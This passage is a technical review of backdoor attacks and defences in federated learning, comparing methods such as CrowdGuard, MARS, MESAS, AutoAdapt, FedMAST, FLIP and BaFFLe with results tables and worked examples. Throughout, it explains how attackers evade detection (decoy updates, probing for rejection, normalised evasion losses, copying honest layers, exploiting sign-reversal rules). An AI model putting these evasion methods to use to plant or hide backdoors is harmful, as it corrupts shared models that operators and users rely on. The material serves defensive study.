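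Suppose that in one layer the validator's own model is at a distance of 2 from the global model, another honest model is at 2.2 and a backdoored one is at 3. Dividing the other two distances by the validator's gives ratios of 1.1 and 1.5. Subtracting one from each and squaring the result gives 0.01 and 0.25, which makes the backdoored model stand out much more clearly. A validator can repeat the test to remove several different backdoors one after another.

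Because malicious validators can lie, the server divides the validators' lists of votes into two clusters, discards the smaller one and adopts the most common list in the larger one. If the server simply counted votes and 49 of 100 validators were malicious, one mistake by an honest validator could leave only 50 votes to reject a backdoored model, one short of a majority.

CrowdGuard runs the checks in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, to stop clients from extracting one another's training data from the models. These environments keep the models secret, but a malicious client can still corrupt its vote by supplying false data to its own protected area. Rieger and colleagues do not analyse attacks on the hardware itself.

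CrowdGuard's standard test used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, nine of them malicious, with strongly uneven data. CrowdGuard identified every client correctly, and did so again in tests that varied the type of backdoor, the amount of poisoned data, the share of malicious clients and the data distribution. In one of these tests, six honest and four malicious clients each had images of a different class, so no validator had images of another client's class. The only failure came in the first round of training from a random starting model. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but according to its results table, it rejected every one. The backdoor did not take hold, and detection was perfect from the next round on.

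An attacker who knows the method can add an evasion term to its training, but it cannot check how its model will behave on the other clients' examples because it does not know them. This is an advantage over tests whose inputs the attacker can reproduce. The evidence is still limited, because the perfect scores come from two small image datasets and the adaptive attacks were designed by the same people as the defence.

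CrowdGuard also requires a lot of communication. With 20 clients, each checking the other 19 models, the server sends out 380 models per round, and with 100 clients it would send 9,900. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds in protected hardware. This load is manageable for a group of hospitals but hardly for phones. Using only some clients as validators would reduce it, but a majority of those validators might be malicious.

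### 3DFed and MARS

3DFed (2023) is an attack designed to evade several kinds of detection at once. It limits how far the backdoored model moves from the global one and adds noise to make malicious updates look different from each other. It also sends decoy updates that look more suspicious than the backdoored ones, to mislead the filter. According to Wan and colleagues, the attacker also plants small markers in its updates and checks for them in the next global model the server sends out. If they are missing, the server probably rejected the update, and the attacker adjusts its settings.

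Wan and colleagues compared defences against three attacks on CIFAR-10, with mildly uneven data. The first attack scales up the backdoored update. The second, CerP, adjusts the trigger to suit the model, so that the parameters need to change less. The table shows the attack success rate, which is about 10% for a clean model.

| Defence | Scaled update | CerP | 3DFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
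| Multi-Krum | 9.7% | 10.0% | 97.3% |
| FLAME | 8.7% | 10.6% | 97.5% |
| DeepSight | 99.9% | 74.2% | 98.9% |
| MARS | 9.4% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

FLAME excluded 56% of the honest clients but only 2.5% of the malicious ones when tested against the 3DFed attack. It stopped the same attack on CIFAR-100, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the method. DeepSight failed even against the simplest attack, although the DeepSight paper had reported complete success against scaled backdoors in its own tests. One of the two sets of results must depend heavily on the set-up.

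MARS, the method of Wan and colleagues, is based on how strongly a trigger can affect each neuron. They define a neuron's backdoor energy as the average change in its output when someone adds the trigger to an input. The server has neither the trigger nor any data, so it cannot measure this, but it can calculate an upper limit:

energy ≤ (neuron's sensitivity) × (product of the earlier layers' sensitivities) × (average size of the trigger)

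Sensitivity here means the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in input, which the server can estimate from the parameters alone. The last two factors are the same for every neuron in a layer, so MARS drops them and uses only the first. This is reasonable for comparing neurons within one model, but MARS compares different clients' models, whose earlier layers also differ, so the first factor approximates the true energy only roughly.

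For each model, the server takes the most sensitive 5% of neurons in every layer and puts their values in one list. It then groups the lists into two clusters. A backdoor may occupy different neurons in different models, so the order of the values shouldn't matter. MARS therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which for lists of equal length means sorting both and averaging the differences between values in the same position. Suppose two backdoored models have the values (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2), and an honest one has (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The two backdoored models are 0.4 apart, while the honest one is 2.0 from the first and 2.4 from the second. Euclidean distance, which compares the values in their original order, would put the first backdoored model closer to the honest one than to the other backdoored one.

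MARS keeps the cluster with the lower values, or both clusters if they are nearly the same. It therefore doesn't need most clients to be honest. Against 3DFed, it identified every client correctly even when 95% were malicious.

That advantage disappeared against an attacker who knew the method. Wan and colleagues added a penalty for high energy to the malicious clients' training. A weak penalty made no difference, but a stronger one pushed the energy of the backdoored models below that of the honest ones. MARS then kept the wrong cluster, excluding 97.5% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones. Attack success reached 100%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 10%.

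The two clusters were still clearly separate, so Wan and colleagues changed the rule to keep the larger one, which restored perfect detection. But this version again requires most clients to be honest, so the experiments don't show protection against an attacker who both knows the method and controls most of the clients. They also suggest that the energy values separate two groups of models more reliably than they identify the malicious one.

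### Direction, frequency and unlearning

AlignIns uses only the clients' updates and, like some earlier defences, examines their direction, but in more detail, including whether individual parameters rise or fall in line with those of other clients. Abacha and colleagues tested it on unevenly distributed data with 20 clients, four of them malicious. On CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on average. On CIFAR-10, AlignIns stopped a backdoor whose trigger the attacker had split among several clients, but an ordinary backdoor succeeded 88% of the time.

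AlignIns also failed on CIFAR-10 against Neurotoxin, which had a 93% success rate. Neurotoxin hides the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, so the overall direction of the update stays normal. Across the three attacks, AlignIns flagged honest clients more often (40% to 42%) than malicious ones (31% to 35%). These figures come from a paper proposing a competing method.

FreqFed converts a model's parameters into frequencies, much as image compression does with pixels, and clusters clients by the low frequencies. MASA makes each model unlearn what it has learned about clean inputs and looks for an unusually large rise in loss. It assumes that the parameters behind a backdoor contribute little to the ordinary task. Unlike FreqFed, which needs only the clients' models, MASA also needs clean inputs.

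### Layer criticality

A backdoor may substantially change only a few layers, and comparing all the parameters at once can hide the difference. FedSurrogate, a defence by Abacha and colleagues, therefore first finds the layers that differ most between clients. For each layer, the server averages one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of clients. It then clusters the clients using only the five layers with the highest averages, again with HDBSCAN and a required majority.

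A second stage tries to correct mistakes, and can remove clients from the majority cluster or readmit some of those outside it. It scores how each client's later layers align with the average update and keeps a running average of the scores over the rounds, so it needs to recognise returning clients. The paper's description of this stage is inconsistent, because it treats high scores as a sign of honesty, yet the method as described removes clients with unusually high scores and readmits those with low ones. Anyone reproducing the method would have to check the code.

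When FedSurrogate judges a client malicious, it replaces the client's five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted client and includes the result at 30% weight. This could preserve useful knowledge from a wrongly flagged client, but a malicious client still controls all its other layers.

The table shows averages over an ordinary backdoor, a split trigger and Neurotoxin.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, FedSurrogate | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FedSurrogate |
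|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.8% | 66.7% | 76.6% | 0.2% |

FedSurrogate flagged at least 98.8% of malicious clients in every test and wrongly flagged between 1% and 9% of honest ones, far fewer than FLAME. But none of the three attacks was designed to evade it. An attacker who knows how the server selects layers could try to spread the backdoor over many of them, or make clients' updates differ more in layers that don't contain it.

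### A backdoor or an unusual dataset?

Most of these signals can have an innocent cause. A client may have few labels because it is a specialised clinic, and clients may disagree about a layer because their patients differ. A malicious client that poisons its data by labelling green cars as birds, then trains normally, would send the same update as an honest client with the same labelling mistakes. Inspecting the model alone cannot show whether the mislabelling was deliberate. This may not matter for the shared model, since the server would want to keep out both updates.

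Excluding a client for having unusual data matters more when that data is correct. A useful test is to give honest clients very different data and see which of them the defence excludes when nobody is attacking. Rieger and colleagues tested CrowdGuard this way on 20 honest clients, 40% of whom had the same main label, and it excluded none. MARS also excluded nobody when there were no attackers, but its clients' data was only mildly uneven. DeepSight slowed training slightly at first and then came close to the accuracy of plain averaging, while Krum's accuracy stopped at 60%.

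Average error rates do not show which honest clients a defence excludes. FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of honest clients on CIFAR-10, or roughly one of the 16 in each round. The rate would be the same whether it flagged a different client each time or always the same one, such as the only hospital with data on a rare disease.

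## Combining several metrics, 2023 to 2026

Krauß and Dmitrienko give the most complete argument for checking several metrics at once. An adaptive attacker already has to balance the strength of the backdoor against evading detection, and each extra metric adds another condition to meet. If the metrics were unrelated, however, the attacker could still meet each condition separately. Krauß and Dmitrienko therefore chose metrics that affect one another, so that an attacker who corrects one tends to disturb another.

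### An attacker with several goals

They also argued that earlier defences had faced attackers that were too weak. An attacker who simply adds up several evasion losses will mostly reduce the largest. If the attack loss is 10 and the two evasion losses are 1 and 0.0001, training will almost ignore the last one. Their strong adaptive attacker first brings all the losses to the same scale:

Loss = α · Loss(attack) + (1 − α) · (λ₁ · Loss₁ + λ₂ · Loss₂ + …)

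Here λ₁ would be 10 and λ₂ would be 100,000, so each loss starts at 10. The attacker calculates these factors only once. Recalculating them worked less well, probably because it put more weight back on metrics whose values already looked like an honest client's.

This attacker can also copy parameters from an honest model. The version of FoolsGold that Krauß and Dmitrienko tested compares only the last layer. The attacker trained an honest model on clean data, copied its last layer, froze that layer and trained the backdoor into the others. The backdoor then got past FoolsGold and reached a 64% success rate.

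### The six metrics of MESAS

The MESAS defence calculates six metrics for each client, both for the whole model and for every layer. L is the client's model and G is the global model.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| COS | one minus the cosine similarity between L and G |
| EUCL | length of the update, ‖L − G‖ |
| COUNT | number of parameters that are higher in L than in G |
| VAR | variance of the parameters of L |
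| MIN | smallest change in any parameter, ignoring zeros |
| MAX | largest change in any parameter |

The metrics complement one another. In a model with four parameters, for example, the updates (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both have length 1, but their COUNT values are 4 and 1 and their MAX values are 0.5 and 1, respectively. Changing the length of an update changes COS, because COS compares whole models. If G is (1, 0) and the update is (0, 1), the angle between L and G is 45 degrees and COS is 0.29. Halving the update reduces the angle to 27 degrees and COS to 0.11.

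COUNT, MIN and MAX are awkward to include in a training loss. COUNT depends only on whether each parameter rose or fell, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. MIN and MAX each depend on one parameter at a time, and once the attacker has corrected that parameter, another becomes the extreme. However, Krauß and Dmitrienko note that an attacker can clip extreme values after training. An attacker can also replace the step in COUNT with a smooth curve, as is common in other kinds of optimisation.

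### Statistical tests and repeated pruning

MESAS has no fixed limit for any metric. Like CrowdGuard, it checks whether the clients' values are spread evenly around the median, but it does so on the server and for each metric separately:

1. For each metric, it lists how far the values above the median are from it, and does the same for the values below.
2. It compares the two lists with a t-test for different means, Levene's test for different variances and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for different distributions. A separate check looks for single values more than three standard deviations from the mean.
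3. If any result is significant, it splits the values into two clusters and marks the clients in the smaller one as malicious.
4. After going through every metric, it removes all marked clients and starts again with the rest, until no test is significant.

Repetition helps because an extreme attack may hide a milder one until the extreme values have gone.

If four honest clients send updates of length 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and three malicious ones send 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the median is 1.1. The values below it are 0.2 away on average and those above it 0.9 away, and a t-test on these distances gives a p-value of about 0.001. MESAS acts on this result only if the p-value is below its significance level, which Krauß and Dmitrienko set at 0.0001 for IID data, 0.001 when all clients have a similarly uneven mix of labels, and 0.03 when the mix differs between clients. MESAS would clearly flag the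 three malicious clients only at the 0.03 level. With more clients, the same gap would give a much smaller p-value.

The operator therefore must know roughly how the clients' data differs, although the server cannot see that data. Krauß and Dmitrienko call choosing the level the main limitation of MESAS and leave automatic selection to future work.

### How MESAS performed

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters. Nine of the 20 clients were malicious, the most that an honest majority allows. Krauß and Dmitrienko say they compared nine existing defences, but their results list ten. The table shows the attack success rate for seven of these after one round, starting from a model trained for 50 clean rounds. In the last column, the mix of labels differs between clients.

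| Defence | More poisoned data | Honest last layer copied | Honest length imitated | Different label mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 64% | 84% | 77% |
| Krum | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
| Multi-Krum | 93% | 94% | 96% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 64% | 65% | 86% | 76% |
| Median | 58% | 60% | 75% | 53% |
| FoolsGold | 2% | 64% | 2% | 76% |
| FLAME | 88% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| FLTrust | 50% | 46% | 75% | 82% |
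| MESAS | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The other three defences (clustering by angle, clipping, and clipping with noise) each left attack success above 60% in all four settings. Several defences did worse than having no defence. When 45% of clients are malicious, a filter that mistakenly removes honest clients can leave malicious clients in the majority.

When the data was IID, MESAS kept accuracy on the main task close to that of averaging only the honest clients. In the most realistic setting, where clients had different label mixes, the model performed its main task poorly, with accuracy below 40% with or without MESAS.

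Krauß and Dmitrienko also tested MESAS against six kinds of backdoor and three untargeted attacks. It kept attack success below 4% for every backdoor and classified at least 95% of clients correctly in the untargeted tests. In several tests it accepted one or two malicious clients, too few to plant the backdoor. Against a backdoor that leaves all training labels correct, it excluded about nine of the 11 honest clients. Krauß and Dmitrienko attribute this to one honest outlier, which left the other honest clients without a majority.

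Results were similar for handwritten digits, traffic signs and smaller networks. In a test on text, the attacker tried to make a language model classify any sentence beginning with "Hey!" as negative, and MESAS identified every client correctly.

The average overhead was 24.37 seconds per round for 20 clients. FLTrust took 25.12 seconds on the same machine, FLAME 7.92 and Krum 6.02, while Auror needed 12 hours. A 24-second overhead matters little if clients train for several minutes.

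When the strong adaptive attacker targeted MESAS, it could imitate honest values of COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX together, but VAR and COUNT still detected it. In a few runs it also matched VAR, but this sharply reduced ordinary accuracy, and it never matched COUNT at the same time. The claim that MESAS resists adaptive attacks therefore depends on VAR and COUNT, since the other four metrics gave no protection against this attacker.

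### What extra tests do to the error rates

Adding tests reduces the number of malicious clients that slip through, but it also gives every honest client more chances to fail. If six independent tests each flag 5% of honest clients, the share that at least one test flags is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

In a round with 40 honest clients, the combined tests would wrongly flag ten or eleven, compared with two for a single test that flags 5%. To bring the combined rate back to 5%, each test could flag only about 0.85% of honest clients, and the tests would then miss more malicious clients.

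Misses become less frequent in the same way. The table assumes that each test flags 5% of honest clients and misses 20% of malicious ones, and that all errors are independent.

| The server excludes a client if | Honest clients excluded | Malicious clients kept |
|---|---|---|
| a single test flags it | 5% | 20% |
| any of three tests flags it | 14% | 0.8% |
| at least two of three tests flag it | 0.7% | 10% |
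| any of six tests flags it | 26% | 0.006% |

The last figure is far too optimistic, because an adaptive attacker looks for updates that all the tests miss. If the attacker finds an update that passes five of the six tests, only the sixth can catch it, and the server again keeps 20% of malicious clients. If the update passes all six, the server keeps every malicious client. The false alarms remain in either case.

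Errors on honest clients aren't independent either. A hospital with unusual patients may send an update that is unusual in length, direction and variance. The total share of excluded clients then stays below 26%, but the same few hospitals are excluded repeatedly.

MESAS checks six metrics for each layer and for the whole model, with three significance tests per metric. If ResNet-18 counts as seven layers, this makes 6 × 8 × 3 = 144 tests before any repetition. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round without attackers would be 1.4% at a significance level of 0.0001 and 99% at 0.03. The tests overlap a great deal, so the real risk is lower. But the loosest level applies where honest clients differ most, and a false alarm there could remove a whole cluster of them.

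### AutoAdapt and the limits of the dilemma

The adversarial trade-off also depends on how well the attacker can optimise. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Krauß, König and colleagues, 2024) presented a better optimisation method, AutoAdapt. Krauß and Dmitrienko, who designed MESAS, both worked on it. The attacker specifies a range of honest values for each metric instead of a fixed weight for each evasion loss. AutoAdapt then automatically increases the pressure on any metric outside its range and removes that pressure once the metric is back inside.

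AutoAdapt could keep both cosine distance and update length within the ranges of honest clients, even separately for each of seven layers. Each metric had an upper and a lower limit in every layer, and the method fully met 26 of these 28 limits and almost met the other two. The backdoor still worked every time in the combined model. The older method, which used one fixed weight, left at least one layer looking suspicious. AutoAdapt was also about 15 times faster than trying nine different weights.

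Krauß and colleagues tested AutoAdapt against Krum, Multi-Krum, FoolsGold and clustering by cosine distance, each of which relies on one kind of distance. AutoAdapt evaded all four. They did not test it against MESAS, and they say they weren't trying to show that it could defeat every defence.

The results therefore do not refute MESAS, which had already been tested against an adaptive attacker that matched cosine distance and length. The experiments do not show that AutoAdapt can also match VAR and COUNT, and it needs a usable loss function for each metric, which COUNT does not readily provide. But the results do weaken the general argument. When the older method matched its target metrics, it caused abnormal spikes in the smallest and largest parameter changes, which MIN and MAX detect. AutoAdapt produced less conspicuous models. Some of the tension between metrics may therefore come from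 crude optimisation and disappear when the attacker uses a better method. MESAS has withstood the attacker its designers built in 2023, but this does not show that it can resist any attacker who knows how it works.

### Weights, layers and changing sensitivity

Other designs differ mainly in how they turn measurements into a decision. *Multi-Metrics Adaptively Identifies Backdoors in Federated Learning* (Huang et al., 2023) combines cosine distance, Euclidean distance and Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in all parameters. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, while Manhattan distance can run into the thousands for a large model and would dominate a simple sum, so the method weights the metrics dynamically. It then averages only the updates from the small group of clients that look most trustworthy.

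Ding, Yang and Huang compared this method with others in *FedDLAD* (2025), using data divided unevenly among 50 clients, ten of them malicious. The method kept attack success to about 3% or less on two simple image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success from about 85% without a defence to 30% when the data was moderately uneven. With more uneven data, it reduced attack success only to 79%, evidently because three distance metrics do not help much when honest clients' updates differ widely.

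FedDLAD uses two layers of detection and then tries to recover honest clients:

1. It calculates the cosine distances between all pairs of client models and separates clients that are poorly connected to their neighbours.
2. For each parameter, it finds the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ of all the clients' values. If a value lies outside the range from Q₁ − μ(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + μ(Q₃ − Q₁), the server reverses its sign.
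3. It averages the trusted clients' updates and "pardons" a limited number of the separated clients whose updates point in the most similar direction.

On uneven data, attack success averaged 77% over three datasets with only the first layer, and adding the second brought it below 4%. The pardon step raised ordinary accuracy by another 1.3 points. On IID data, the first layer alone was enough. Ding and colleagues also tried replacing outlying values with zero or the median, but attack success on CIFAR-10 then stayed above 40%. Reversing the sign probably works better because it pushes the model away from the backdoor.

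That step has an obvious weakness. In the earlier example, the clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10. With μ = 1.5, a common choice in statistics, the normal range is 0.55 to 1.75, so the server turns 10 into −10. If the first layer has not separated the malicious client, the average becomes −1.14. An attacker who knew the rule could send −10 instead, which the server would turn into 10, and the average would return to the undefended 2.86. Ding and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew their method.

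The server can also reverse honest updates based on rare data. If eight hospitals send 0 for a parameter and two send 1, both quartiles are 0, so the server changes both 1s to −1. The model would then move away from what those two hospitals had learned.

FAROS adapts the sensitivity of its test to each round. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, built it on an earlier defence called Scope, which raises every value in a normalised update to a fixed power so that large changes stand out more. With a power of 3, values of 1 and 0.5 become 1 and 0.125. FAROS chooses the power from D, the variance of the clients' cosine distances from their common centre:

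φ = 1 + (φmax − 1) · e^(−kD)

When the updates are very similar, D is small and the power is close to its maximum, which helps expose a well-hidden attack. When the updates are widely spread, the power falls towards 1 so that unusual honest clients are less likely to stand out. The server then averages the few updates most similar to all the others and keeps the clients closest to that average. FAROS uses only cosine distance, so it adapts one metric rather than combining several.

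With 20 of 200 clients in each round, FAROS reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to 0.5% to 3.4% across three attacks, compared with 1.6% to 5.1% for Scope, according to the main table in the FAROS paper. These gains are hard to judge because the paper's text and tables are inconsistent. For one attack, the table gives 2.67% and the text gives 4.67%, a difference almost as large as the claimed improvement over Scope. Malicious clients also help to determine D, so one that deliberately sends an unusual update could widen the spread and make the test less sensitive to other malicious clients. 3DFed uses decoys in a similar way.

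Sibai, presented in 2025, uses a learned classifier to make the decision. This avoids choosing weights and limits by hand, but the accuracy of any such classifier depends on how closely its training examples resemble the attacks and honest clients it is later applied to.

### FedMAST

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents FedMAST, a defence that combines seven kinds of evidence, called axes. FedMAST starts with 22 features of each update, including its length, its direction and how the change is distributed among layers, and adds six more for the spectral axis.

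| Axis | What the server examines | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Round | the features compared with other clients in the round | one vote |
| Squeeze | four pairs of related features, each judged jointly | one vote |
| History | the features compared with those of earlier accepted updates | one vote |
| Spectral drift | lasting changes in the structure of later layers | can exclude a client alone |
| Anchor | raw distance from earlier accepted updates | helps to re-select clients |
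| Trajectory | changes in a client's features over time | affects ranking only |
| Momentum | how suspicious a client looked before | affects ranking only |

The server normally excludes a client that receives two of the three votes. If a round looks suspicious overall, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates instead of their mean.

The squeeze axis resembles the interlocking metrics of MESAS. For two features with standardised deviations a and b, the score is √(a² + b²). If both deviations are 2.5, neither exceeds a limit of 3, but the joint score of about 3.5 does. One pair is an update's distance from its historical baseline and the size of the change in a late layer, because an attacker might keep the total change small by concentrating it in that layer.

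The spectral axis measures whether the changes within a layer follow one dominant pattern or many. It takes a running average of the signed deviations over a client's appearances, with a weight of 0.7 on the past. As with client momentum, averaging preserves a steady drift but reduces random variation, here to about 42% of its original size.

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds, with ten of the 100 clients taking part in each round. The table compares FedMAST with the better of the defences they chose for each attack.

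| Attack | Malicious clients per round | Attack success, other defence | Attack success, FedMAST | Honest updates rejected by FedMAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled update with evasion term | 1 | 86% (trimmed mean) | 2.6% | 16% |
| Neurotoxin | 1 | 94% (trimmed mean) | 1.1% | 10% |
| Few critical layers | 1 | 100% (Multi-Krum) | 1.0% | 15% |
| Layer-by-layer alignment | 3 | 95% (FLAME) | 1.6% | 24% |
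| Split trigger | 4 | 90% (FLAME) | 0.9% | 4% |
| 3DFed | 3 | 85% (FLAME) | 1.2% | 10% |

The tests also show that the axes are far from independent. Each of the three voting axes caught every malicious update from 3DFed, while the spectral axis caught none. Against layer-by-layer alignment, which makes every layer of the malicious update point in an honest direction, the spectral axis caught 89% but each voting axis caught less than 2%, so three votes gave hardly more protection than one. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the spectral axis, the share of malicious updates that FedMAST caught fell from 99.7% to 29.6%, and attack success rose from 1.2% to 24%. Simply adding the spectral features to the other 22 didn't help, because the decisive evidence was the direction of the drift over time.

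Detection was only part of the reason attack success rates were low. The server also fell back on the median in 98% of the rounds with layer-by-layer alignment and in every round with a split trigger. In addition, the main tests gave FedMAST statistics from 50 earlier rounds without attackers. In a separate test without this history, it accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds, and attack success reached 20%. It rejected all malicious updates after that.

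Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST against an adaptive attacker designed to imitate honest updates in length, direction and the distribution of change among layers. FedMAST rejected all the attacker's updates and kept attack success at about 1%, compared with 26% for FLAME and 99% for AlignIns. But the attacker did not target the spectral axis, and only one malicious client took part in each round. Subramanian and colleagues leave attacks on the spectral record, and clients that return under new identities, to future work.

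FedMAST added only 2.7 seconds to a round, but it repeatedly rejected some honest clients. Across the six attacks, five clients' datasets made up 6.5% of honest appearances but a third of wrongful rejections, and the server rejected their updates 69% of the time. In the test with layer-by-layer alignment, the five most frequently rejected clients had much the same mix of labels as everyone else, so label mix did not explain the pattern. Ordinary accuracy in that test fell only from 95.7% before the attack to 95.3% at the end, so an operator watching accuracy alone would not have noticed that the model was learning very little from these clients.

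## Checks at several phases of one round, 2020 to 2026

MESAS and FedMAST take many measurements, but all at the same point, after the updates have reached the server. A defence can also act before an update exists, or after the server has combined it with the others. Authors call these points phases, though the word can also mean a stretch of many rounds, such as the early part of a training run. Here it means a point in the cycle of training, aggregation and use.

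The names of the phases vary too. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences into pre-aggregation, in-aggregation and post-aggregation. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training, in-training and post-training, where pre-training means the moment before a client trains on its own data.

Suppose a malicious client stamps a yellow square on 100 of its photographs of cars, labels them as birds and trains on them. A defender has a different opportunity to counter this attack at each phase of the round.

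| Phase | What a defender can do there |
|---|---|
| Local training | see the stamped images and their labels |
| Before aggregation | examine the update by itself and know who sent it |
| During aggregation | limit the update's effect on single parameters without judging the client |
| After aggregation | test the combined model, including the joint effect of several malicious updates |
| After training | see the inputs that people really use, eventually including some with a yellow square |

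The server has no access to the first phase. Most of the exclusion methods described so far act in the second. After aggregation, the server can detect a problem with the model but cannot tell from the model alone which client caused it.

### Local training

The stamped photographs exist only on the malicious client's machine, so a filter for them has to run on hardware that the attacker controls. Wehbi and colleagues therefore designed FL-PBM to run in a trusted execution environment, as CrowdGuard's checks do. It processes the images of each label separately:

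1. It adds a harmless mark to all the images as a common baseline, and condenses each image into a few numbers with principal component analysis.
2. It divides the images into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It accepts this split only if the clusters are very clearly separated.
3. It removes the harmless marks, deletes the suspicious images and uses the pattern they share to work out where the trigger probably is.
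4. It blurs that area in the remaining images that most resemble the deleted ones.

In tests on two traffic-sign datasets, 30% of the clients in each round were malicious and the trigger was a half-transparent triangle in the corner. After 200 rounds, attacks succeeded at most about 5% of the time, and accuracy was between 86% and 97%. With plain averaging, attack success often stayed above 90%.

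Wehbi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew how the filter worked, and such an attacker could exploit step 2. If a client has 100 real photographs of birds and labels 150 stamped photographs of cars as birds, the real birds form the smaller cluster and the filter deletes them. The protected hardware must also run the training and certify the result, because otherwise the client could filter its data as required and then send a different update.

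FLIP needs no cooperation from malicious clients, because the honest ones train against the backdoor. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, have each honest client search for a trigger that works on the current global model. Stamping a trigger on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where δ is the trigger's pattern and the mask m sets how strongly it covers each pixel. The client looks for the smallest mask that makes the model choose a given wrong label, by minimising

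Loss(x′, wrong label) + α · ‖m‖₁

If the model already contains the backdoor from the example, a small yellow square should be enough to make it classify cars as birds, so the search should find a similar trigger. The client then stamps this trigger on its own images, keeps their correct labels and trains on them together with its clean data, so its update weakens the backdoor. Under sustained attack, the finished model also gives no classification for inputs on which its confidence is below 30% or 40%, depending on the dataset. The server needs no data and does not have to inspect individual updates.

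Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP with ten clients per round, four of them malicious, and unevenly distributed data. When each attacker took part in only one round, most older defences worked well enough. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell to 6% with the trimmed mean and 8% with FLIP, and the trimmed mean had higher accuracy. The table shows the harder case, in which malicious clients took part in every round after the model had converged.

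| Dataset | Accuracy: averaging | Accuracy: Krum | Accuracy: FLIP | Attack success: averaging | Attack success: Krum | Attack success: FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.7% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 100% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Clothing | 80.4% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 100% | 20.0% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 40.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% | 18.8% | 22.9% |

Krum did about as well as FLIP on the two simpler datasets, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that all existing defences fail in this setting is too strong. On CIFAR-10, however, Krum lost nearly half its accuracy, and the other eight defences left attack success above 60%.

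FLIP also comes with a proof that it will not lower the model's loss on triggered inputs, provided that the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. The proof covers a linear model with one honest and one malicious client. A client cannot check how close its reconstruction is, because it does not know the real trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed patches as triggers and leave others, such as reflections, to future work.

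### During aggregation

*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) introduces a learning rate whose sign the server sets separately for each parameter. The server counts +1 for every client that raised the parameter and −1 for every client that lowered it. If the total is at least θ or at most −θ, the server applies the average update as usual. Otherwise it multiplies the learning rate by −1, which moves the parameter by the same amount in the opposite direction.

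Suppose θ is 4 and two of ten clients are malicious and send 3. Four honest clients send 0.1 and the other four send −0.1. Six updates are positive and four are negative, so their signs sum to 2. Because this is below θ, the server reverses the average update of 0.6 and changes the parameter by −0.6, opposite to the direction the attackers wanted.

An attacker could also exploit the rule. In the same example, two malicious clients that expected the honest ones to be split could send −3, and the server would turn the average of −0.6 into 0.6. The rule also needs a separate limit on length, because it counts signs but averages values. If seven of the eight honest clients had sent −0.1, the signs would have totalled −4, and the server would have applied the average of 0.54, as the attackers wanted. Honest disagreement can also trigger a reversal, which poses the same risk to clients with rare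 data as in FedDLAD.

### After aggregation

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, wanted a defence that works with secure aggregation, so they inspect only the combined model. In each round the server sends the new global model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with about 20 earlier models that it has accepted. The clients then judge the new model on their own data:

1. For each class, a client measures how many of its examples from that class the model gets wrong, and how many others the model wrongly assigns to it.
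2. It calculates how much these error rates changed from each model to the next. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per step.
3. It votes to reject the new model if the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones.
4. The server discards the new model and returns to the previous one if enough clients vote against it, for example five out of ten.

A backdoor that makes a model classify some cars as birds usually changes its errors on cars or birds slightly, even on clean images. The attacker can correct this on its own data but, as with CrowdGuard, not on the other clients' data. In BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 tests, one client replaced the global model with a version that classified cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the clients that judged the model had such pictures. When the server voted alongside the clients, BaFFLe caught every attack and wrongly rejected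 3% to 4% of clean models. A server that used only its own data wrongly rejected 11% to 19%.

BaFFLe also caught every attack by attackers who had first made sure that their poisoned model passed the test on their own data. A server working alone missed a third of these attacks in two of three settings. Judging by the rates, there were probably only about nine attempts per setting, so the evidence is limited. With 10 earlier models instead of 20, BaFFLe missed every attack on a set of handwritten characters.

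Malicious clients can also lie when they vote. Andreina and colleagues found that up to half of the voters may honestly misjudge a poisoned model, and calculated that the defence can then tolerate at most three malicious clients among ten voters. Random selection will exceed this limit in some rounds, as it also does with Krum's limit. The extra models add about 200 MB of downloads for each selected client, which compression could reduce to about 20 MB.

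A rejection also discards the honest clients' work, and it doesn't show the server which clients to exclude. An attacker with a client in every round could therefore stop training by triggering a rejection each time. A backdoor that grows slowly over many rounds might pass, because each accepted model becomes part of the standard for judging the next. The tests covered only attacks that planted the whole backdoor in one round.

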